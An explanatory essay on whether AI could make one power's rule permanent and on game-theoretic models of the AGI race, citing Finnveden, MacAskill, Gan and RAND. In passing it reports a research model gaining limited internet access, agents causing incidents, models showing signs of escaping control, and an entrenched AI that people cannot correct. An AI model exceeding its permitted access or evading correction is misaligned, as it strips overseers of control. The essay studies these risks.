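Finnveden and colleagues cite an estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance each century of wiping out humanity or permanently ending civilisation. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as the present one would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting a million years. One run by AI should do better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are dangerous mainly because their dust could block out the sun for years and kill the plants that people and animals depend on, but computers could keep running on nuclear power.

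People would be a bigger threat than asteroids. Finnveden and colleagues consider an extreme solution, in which a loyal AI watches every person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight Nvidia chips that together could perhaps match the computation of a human brain. Renting a set for each of 8 billion people would have cost $700 trillion a year, several times the world's annual output. But the price of computation has fallen by sixfold to 300-fold per decade. A 300-fold fall would cut the bill to about $2.3 trillion a year, which the world could afford today, while a sixfold fall would leave it at $117 trillion. AGI could also make the world much richer.

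They doubt so much surveillance would be necessary. A dominant institution might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, raising a rival army, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. It could leave people free to do everything else, and even let them vote to change its policies.

All of this assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person, and that some institution already dominates the world militarily and economically. Finnveden and colleagues argue that permanence would then be feasible, but they do not claim that anyone will choose it. Perhaps hardly anyone would build an institution they could not change later, or most people might reach similar values after enough thought, which would make it matter less who was in charge at the start. They are more confident about storage and defence than about keeping an AI's goals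 fixed. Leaving aside contact with aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

### How a short hold on power could become a long one

MacAskill thinks events within the lifetimes of people alive now could plausibly settle much of the long-term future. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he describes how a dominant power might train an AGI to understand a constitution and enforce it. The AGI could run the country itself, or settle disputes among military and police AIs, all built to obey the constitution. The power would keep copies of the original AGI and start one up to check that the working AIs had not drifted. He compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving it to the Supreme Court.

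Rulers who lived forever could make their rule permanent without a constitution. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind in the 1950s and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks that regime could have lasted indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues warn that copies of a human mind could come into conflict because each would pursue its own happiness. Every copy of Stalin would presumably want to be in charge, so the regime might have been less stable than MacAskill supposes.

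A dictator could design a population that supports the regime, and would then not need to spy on it. MacAskill expects most new minds after AGI to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's preferences too. A democracy could also stop moral progress by accident, if it gave every new mind the moral views of the day. People might even make their own beliefs permanent, as a religious zealot could by choosing never to doubt again.

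A ruler would not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill gives the example of a world government that will very probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses those years to secure another 20, then those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

How long such a government lasts depends on what "very probably" means. The next table shows its chance of surviving for different lengths of time, assuming a 5 per cent chance that it falls in the first ten years.

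| Risk after the first ten years | 1,270 years | 10,230 years | 10.5 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in every decade | 0.1% | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| 5% in each period, with each period twice as long as the last | 70% | 60% | 36% |
| Half the previous period's risk, with each period twice as long as the last | 90% | 90% | 90% |

In the middle row, the government becomes safer each year but will still fall eventually. To have a good chance of lasting for ever, it has to make each period both longer and safer than the last. MacAskill does not show that a government could keep doing this. Most of the risk comes in the early periods, when its methods are least developed.

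People might take steps toward permanent rule without wanting to rule forever. Finnveden and colleagues point out that AI could think much faster than people, so politics could speed up too. If digital minds lived through a thousand years of their own time in each calendar year, a human leader who wanted 30 peaceful years would need a government that could survive 30,000 years of politics. Once the leader had built such a government, making it last even longer might take little extra effort.

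MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. The variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose the future will be either very good or very bad, and the odds are now even. The variance would fall by a third if we learned by 2100 that the odds were 79 to 21, in either direction. An expected fall of a third could also mean a one in three chance that the outcome is settled by then and a two in three chance that the odds are still even.

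The figure is a personal judgement, not an estimate of how likely one developer is to win. It includes human extinction and AI takeover, but MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to other events, such as treaties and the settlement of space.

### Mistakes and changes of mind

The founders of a permanent institution could get its goals wrong. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that nobody can write down a complete set of values, because real decisions involve far too many interacting considerations to evaluate. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical AI from 2026 that gives too little weight to the welfare of digital minds. By 2050 people realise this was a mistake, but the AI is too entrenched to correct.

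Storing the founders' minds would help with cases they did not foresee, but not with mistakes they would make themselves. One reader of *AGI and Lock-in* imagined a civilisation committed to maximising happiness. One of its AIs finds an argument that a new kind of mind would produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. The argument is flawed, but all the civilisation's AIs accept it because they share the same flaw in reasoning, so they build minds that do not serve the original purpose. Finnveden broadly agreed that this could happen. He suggested having many different people and AIs check each argument, and thought an open-minded society with plenty of time would probably get things right.

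An extremely cautious institution could instead forbid its AIs to do any philosophy, though Finnveden thought this would be a bad idea. The reader answered that it matters little whether permanence is feasible if achieving it means losing 99 per cent of the future's potential value. That is a good reason not to want such an institution, but a fanatical or careless ruler might build one anyway. A mistaken goal can also last as long as a sound one, so the founders might create something permanent that they would have hated.

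Rulers may also change their minds. MacAskill accepts that a world dictator might give up power or reconsider their values, but thinks this is less likely because a dictator never has to hear an opposing view. His example of a government that keeps extending its rule assumes that it wants to do so every time. That is believable for 10 or 20 years, but over thousands of years the government would have to keep itself from changing its mind, perhaps by handing power to an AI that would ignore its later wishes. Many rulers would hesitate to do that because they would no longer be in control.

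In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill (2025) hopes that people can use the same process to keep their options open. The country that led in AI might pause its development for a month, and extend the pause if people needed more time to think. Or it might invite every country to write a constitution that lasted only a year. A commenter replied that a series of constitutions, each lasting longer than the last, could itself gradually lead to lock-in. Hanson raises a similar objection to MacAskill's book, arguing that a central power strong enough to limit competition so that humanity can reflect might become the permanent ruler that MacAskill fears.

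Hanson also thinks MacAskill's argument needs a power that takes over the world and keeps its values, and that only a very fast takeoff like the one Bostrom describes could produce one. MacAskill's argument in his 2025 paper does not require a sudden jump. But he expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than the rest because even a small lead in an intelligence explosion could soon become decisive, a claim Kokotajlo came to doubt.

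Karnofsky admits that lock-in is one of the less developed parts of his case that this is the most important century, and he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". But he thinks most of the case would survive without it, because a world run by something very unlike humans would be a momentous change even if that world kept changing for billions of years.

Aliens might eventually end a locked-in regime. Hanson expects rival civilisations to arrive in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden and colleagues think first contact is probably billions of years away. The regime may therefore not last for ever, but people could live under it for a very long time.

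### Permanence without a single winner

Several powers could make an outcome permanent together. Two countries could agree on a treaty and build AIs, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls "treaty bots", to enforce it even after both countries came to regret it. Each country would need a way to check that all the other's military and police AIs obeyed the treaty. MacAskill thinks future methods of reading an AI's internal workings could make that possible. Nobody can do this reliably yet, so neither country could be sure that the other had not built in an exception for itself.

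AI-enforced treaties would remove a common cause of war, countries' inability to trust each other's promises. A weaker country might accept a fifth of the resources in space if it were certain that the stronger one could never take more. It would then have less reason to sabotage the stronger country's AI, and the stronger country would have less reason to conquer it. The division would be permanent even though neither side had won everything.

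The world could also become stable without a treaty if defence were much easier than attack. In the past, new weapons have always ended the defender's advantage, as cannon did by making castles vulnerable, but at technological maturity there would be no new weapons left to invent. MacAskill thinks star systems might be especially easy to defend, so whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. Easy defence does not by itself favour a single winner, because it would preserve whatever division existed when settlement ended, whether ten countries each held a tenth of the galaxy or one held nearly all of it.

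Competition could also have a permanent result that nobody chose. Hanson points out that rivalry among many groups might eventually make one set of values the most common because those values help groups compete. Karnofsky describes a future in which the most aggressive and hard-working digital beings fill most of the galaxy and do little except pursue resources. Individual winners would change, but the character of society would stay much the same.

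Karnofsky contrasts this with a world where governments can make whatever they like permanent and with one that remains open to change. Even an open society might need some permanent rules, for example to prevent anyone from seizing total power. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that only a vote or further moral thought can change, which would make the procedure permanent but leave the result open.

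### The first builder and whoever comes later

*AGI and Lock-in* assumes that an institution already dominates the world, or that most major powers agree to create one, so it is evidence about what a winner could do, not who will win. A developer that reached AGI a few months before its rivals would still need to defeat or persuade everyone else before it could use any of these methods to make its position permanent. It would also need AI that stayed loyal, and it would have to want to rule forever.

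Finnveden and colleagues do not expect permanent institutions to become feasible as soon as AGI arrives, because AI with sufficiently stable goals could take longer to develop. A developer with a seven-month lead might lose that lead before it had finished testing whether its AI could be trusted for years.

Karnofsky argues that a society that remains open has many chances to become permanently closed, while a few years under rulers who want permanence might be enough. If the chance of this were 1 per cent per century, the cumulative chance would reach 63 per cent after 10,000 years. The argument assumes that an open society cannot bring the risk in each century close to zero, but it might be able to do so with permanent rules of its own. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show that whoever built the first AGI would have a special advantage. At those odds, there is only a 1 per cent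 chance that the permanent rulers emerge in the first century, and the company or country that built the first AGI may no longer exist by the time they do.

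## What does belief in a single winner do to the race?

Nobody knows yet whether the first AGI would take everything, but developers and governments have to decide now how fast to build it. Those who expect a single winner have more reason to cut corners, because they think they will get nothing if they come second.

### What second place is worth

An invented game shows how much this belief matters. Two developers each choose whether to be careful or to race. Coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth *s*, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The chance of disaster is 10 per cent if both are careful, 20 per cent if one races and 40 per cent if both race. A lone racer comes first 80 per cent of the time. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to come first.

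The table shows a developer's expected payoff in each case. If second place is worth nothing, a lone racer can expect 64, which is its chance of avoiding disaster (0.8) times its chance of winning (0.8) times the prize (100).

| Developer's choice | *s* = 0, rival careful | *s* = 0, rival races | *s* = 80, rival careful | *s* = 80, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 45 | 16 | 81 | 67 |
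| Race | 64 | 30 | 77 | 54 |

When second place is worthless, racing is better whatever the rival does. Both developers therefore race and expect 30 each, although they would expect 45 each if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If second place is worth 80, each developer does better by being careful, whatever the rival does, and the risk of disaster stays at 10 per cent.

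If second place is worth between about 41 and 66, each developer does best by doing the opposite of its rival. At 50, for example, a developer with a careful rival gets 72 by racing and 67.5 by being careful, but with a racing rival it gets 45 by racing and 48 by being careful. Each developer then has reason to convince the other that it will never slow down.

Developers act on what they believe second place is worth, and they may be wrong. Suppose second place is worth 80, but two developers both think it is worthless. Both race, which raises the risk of disaster from 10 to 40 per cent and cuts each developer's expected payoff from 81 to 54. If only one of them makes this mistake, the risk still doubles to 20 per cent, and even the racer's expected payoff falls to 77.

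Second place can also have a value of 0 even if the winner doesn't take everything. A government that thought living under a rival's influence was as bad as a disaster would make the same choices.

### Models of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team gets 1 if it builds AI successfully, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, or how much worse a team considers a rival's success than its own. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus precautions wins. The risk of disaster depends on the winner's precautions.

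The next table applies their formulas to a case in which ability and precautions both run from 0 to 1.

| Teams and what they know | Risk of disaster if second place is worth nothing | Risk if it is worth half as much as first |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams, which know nobody's ability | 50% | 0% |
| Two teams, each of which knows its own | 67% | 56% |
| Two teams, which know everyone's | 67% | 42% |
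| Five teams, which know nobody's ability | 80% | 60% |
| Five teams, each of which knows its own | 83% | 72% |
| Five teams, which know everyone's | 83% | 67% |

In this model, less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. Adding teams usually makes it more dangerous, but not when each team knows only its own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners on safety. Giving teams more information about where they stand also makes the race more dangerous, because a team that doesn't know its position has less to gain from cutting corners.

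When all competitors know each other's ability, the leader can take precautions equal to its lead divided by *e*, the difference in value between first and second place. If first place is worth 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader takes only 30 per cent of full precautions when second place is worth nothing, but can take all of them when second place is worth 0.7.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three laboratories that all keep their businesses if there is no catastrophe, and one also wins a prize. In his main example, the winner ends up with four times as much as each loser. He fits the model to a scenario in which racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses the best human scientists, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Changing only the size of the prize affects the risk as follows.

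| Value of losing compared with winning | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 81% |
| One quarter | 75% |
| One half | 49% |

The risk also depends on how much arriving early improves a laboratory's chance of winning. In the main example, a laboratory a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 per cent of the time, so this is far from a strict winner-take-all race. If speed had no effect on who won, the three would take 55 months and the risk would be 12 per cent. A common rule on how much computing power each could use for research would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent.

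These results do not estimate the real danger, because Gan assumed the starting risk of 75 per cent. They also change with that assumption. On average across two methods of calculation, competition for the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing, but only 44 per cent if the starting risk is 25 per cent. The rest arises because each laboratory ignores most of the danger it creates for the others.

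Firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms that see great value in being first divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, the industry puts more into speed and the chance of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical number, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explains in a UChicago Harris article (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

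Suppose the winner gains 100, the losers gain nothing, and every firm loses 200 in a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 40 per cent whoever wins, the winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 and a loser can expect −80. Every firm would prefer a world without AGI, but each would much rather win than lose. If losers gained 80 from a safe AGI, they could expect −32, and firms would have much less reason to hurry.

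This may explain why some heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while spending billions to go faster. A rule that slowed everyone would let them be careful without losing to a rival. In the model, restricting resources can also backfire. When there are few firms, giving each one more resources can lower the risk because they spend some of them on safety, but above the critical number of firms it raises the risk.

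Economists don't agree that more competitors make a race worse. Polborn (2025), who co-wrote that paper, had earlier studied a different model in which danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but additional competitors make everyone less reckless. So it is hard to tell from theory alone whether merging two AI companies would help.

RAND's model concerns two countries instead of firms. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that the second country still benefits because it can adopt AGI after the first has built it. The first country gets *A* and the second gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that holds back while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, below one half, of coming first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

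(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 100, *x* is 0.2 and second place is worth nothing, accelerating is the best choice unless the harm from the danger exceeds 30. If second place is worth 80, that threshold falls to 6.

Even then, the countries may not hold back. In the invented game, being careful could be best even against a racer, because a second racer doubled the danger. In RAND's model, the loss from acceleration is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do so too. If second place is worth 80 and the loss is 10, a country should hold back only if it is more than 60 per cent sure that its rival will too. If the loss is 30, the threshold falls to 20 per cent.

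In a version with many rounds, restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. Suppose second place is worthless, the danger counts as a loss of 10, and each country sticks to one policy until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint works only if holding back together earns a country about 2 more per round than accelerating alone would. At 50 per cent, it has to earn 20 more. In practice, better AI brings in more revenue, so a country that held back would probably earn less.

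Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops AGI and that AGI is a sudden break from earlier AI. Both assumptions favour the idea of a race with a clear winner, even though the loser gets something. The researchers acknowledge that a second mover might even do better than the first by learning from its work.

How much racing improves a country's chance of winning also depends on luck. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes a measure of technological uncertainty. Under its formula and its assumption about how far a racer cuts safety, a country level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent if it races and the rival does not, when uncertainty is 0.1. When uncertainty is 0.5, the chance rises only to 57 per cent. A government that thinks speed will secure victory may be overestimating how predictable the research is.

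Developers could also deliberately make second place more valuable. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* examines a promise by firms to give much of any enormous profits from AI to good causes, and finds that sharing the risk of losing in this way encourages safer development. Firms would have to be willing to join regardless of what others did, and to believe that the winner would pay. The promise would be least useful in the scenario people fear most, where the winner has a decisive strategic advantage and could break it.

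### The case for staying ahead

Many people who want the democracies to win accept that a race is dangerous but think losing would be worse. In his 2024 essay, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its supply of chips, build quickly, and delay its adversaries' access to the same equipment. He hoped the result might be an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position the democracies held when the Cold War ended. On this view, if a democracy stops building, AGI will still be built, and a less scrupulous, unelected government will get there first.

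People who hold this view take little reassurance from nuclear deterrence. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes someone who argues that a nuclear power under attack can still fire back, but a country cannot suddenly build its own AGI after a rival has switched one on. The same person expects any treaty to be nearly impossible to enforce and concludes that "there is no pause button".

Katzke and Futerman oppose racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), but they give an example of why a government might choose it. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it estimates a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. Building superintelligence then halves the chance of an outcome that bad. Someone who cared much more about human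 extinction than about Chinese dominance could reach the opposite conclusion from the same numbers.

Supporters also argue that a lead allows time for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, and the models partly support this. The leader in *Racing to the Precipice* takes more precautions when it is further ahead. In Gan's model, a common rule that delays the laboratories by at most 12 months still cuts the risk from 75 to 47 per cent.

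But all the laboratories have to slow down together. If all of Gan's three laboratories follow the best common rule, the risk falls to 6 per cent. If only one slows to that pace, the others reduce the share of computing power they devote to research only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the risk falls only to 57 per cent. Because OpenAI and Anthropic were roughly level in late 2026, neither could use its seven-month lead over China to work on safety without falling behind the other, unless both agreed to do so or the government made them.

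### The case that the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and want above all to survive. These assumptions make racing attractive, but they argue that a country would have to get past three dangers to benefit from winning.

The first danger is war, because rivals would see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. Good security would not solve this, since rivals who can't keep up by stealing the research have more reason to use force. The second danger is losing control of the AI. An AI that could defeat any army would be the worst kind to lose control of, and it would probably give a decisive advantage only if it improved very quickly, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of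 the AI would have the same advantage over their own citizens, and could end democracy even in a country that entered the race to defend it.

If all this is right, neither country wants to build superintelligence if the other does not. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it is more than 11 per cent sure that the other will, so an inspection system could be useful even if it missed a lot. In their example of the United States and China, holding back is the better choice once inspections cut the chance that China builds superintelligence below 10 per cent.

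The 11 per cent figure depends on cooperation being worth five times as much as racing alone. With the RAND payoffs above and a cost of 10, the figure was 60 per cent. A government that is confident it can control its AI and trusts itself with the power will also value winning much more than Katzke and Futerman do.

They expect that inspectors could find a superintelligence project by looking for huge data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to tell apart from most civilian AI. They admit that this would get harder if developers could spread training over many sites or use fewer chips. Kaplan noted that outsiders have typically overestimated the training compute of Claude models. A secret project might likewise be smaller than inspectors expected.

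Katzke and Futerman's argument is strongest against people who expect AI to give the leader a sudden, decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that if AI spread gradually, other countries could keep up and the leader would not gain such an advantage. In that case, a country could try to stay ahead in ordinary AI without provoking a war, but it would also have much less reason to fear coming second.

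### How talk of a race can start one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race can do harm even if nobody is racing. The language can make safety rules look like a handicap and cooperation with rivals look naive, and it can frighten rivals into speeding up. They treated the dangers of an actual race and of somebody winning it as separate problems. They wanted leaders to describe AI as something countries could develop together for everyone's benefit.

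The "missile gap" is a precedent. In the late 1950s, many American politicians and officials believed that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. In September 1961, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for such missiles, and the United States was in fact ahead. By then the United States had sped up its missile programmes.

An episode in 2026 fits the warning that race talk weakens safety rules. In May, Donald Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he disliked the text. According to Newsday, he told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He later signed a version that relied on AI companies to cooperate voluntarily. He might have weakened the order anyway, to please the companies or because he dislikes regulation, and the race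 may only have been the easiest reason to give.

### Do developers behave as if the winner takes everything?

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. A developer in a strict winner-take-all race would not stop for that long while a rival kept going.

OpenAI's eleven-day pause was short. At 14 points a year, the best score on Epoch AI's index rises by about 0.4 points in that time, and OpenAI drew level with Anthropic's record about seven weeks after the pause ended. In Yudkowsky's example, a state's one-day lead decides who controls the world. The pause suggests that OpenAI did not believe a week or two would matter that much, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI would accept a six-month delay.

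Even a developer that thinks second place is worthless should sometimes pause. If a pause lowers its chance of winning from 50 to 49 per cent but raises its chance of avoiding disaster from 80 to 82 per cent, its chance of winning safely rises slightly. OpenAI may also have worried about customers and regulators, since its agents had already caused several public incidents that year.

Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast companies may develop AI. Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model at all, though the audits could reduce the risk if they led companies to spend more on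 safety. Companies that expected a single winner could have signed it without hurting their chances of winning.

### Do governments?

American policy has been inconsistent with a strict race. A government that thought a few months' lead could settle who rules the world would not let its main rival buy the chips to catch up, yet the United States licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. In November 2026 it tightened its chip controls, as a government in a strict race would, but a government that wanted only a military or commercial edge might have done the same.

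The two governments were also talking, and in September they agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

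None of these commitments would slow either country much, so they are weak evidence that either would give up a chance to win. They do count against the claim that the two governments cannot agree on anything in this area. An agreement to let inspectors into data centres would be much stronger evidence, because both governments would be giving up secrecy that they would want to keep in a strict race.

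The main reason Americans give for hurrying to build AGI is that China will otherwise get there first, so their argument depends heavily on whether China's leaders are racing for it. Some Chinese companies do want to build it. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that he was aiming for superintelligence.

The Chinese government has put more emphasis on using AI. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Abraham and colleagues also mention evidence that China may be focusing on spreading AI through its economy, while the United States focuses on the most advanced models.

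In 2025 Chinese regulators told large technology companies to stop buying some of the chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. A government that expected AGI to decide everything within a few years would probably have wanted every chip it could get. Building a domestic chip industry is a better strategy for a longer contest, although the regulators may also have judged that these chips were not worth having.

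China has also let its companies publish their best models for anyone, including Americans, to download. Allowing this would be strange in a winner-take-all race, but publishing makes some sense for companies that are behind, because it attracts users and puts pressure on American companies to lower their prices.

More recent evidence suggests that China's leadership takes the most extreme risks from AI seriously. In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that advanced models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. A government that believes this has a reason to want an agreement, as Katzke and Futerman argue. It also has a reason to start its own secret project if it thinks the United States will not stop.

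The public record therefore fits better with a government that wants to stay close to the frontier and get rich from AI than with one staking everything on being first. It can't rule out a secret effort, but the evidence for one would be much stronger if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models and the government began gathering scarce chips in a few closely guarded sites.
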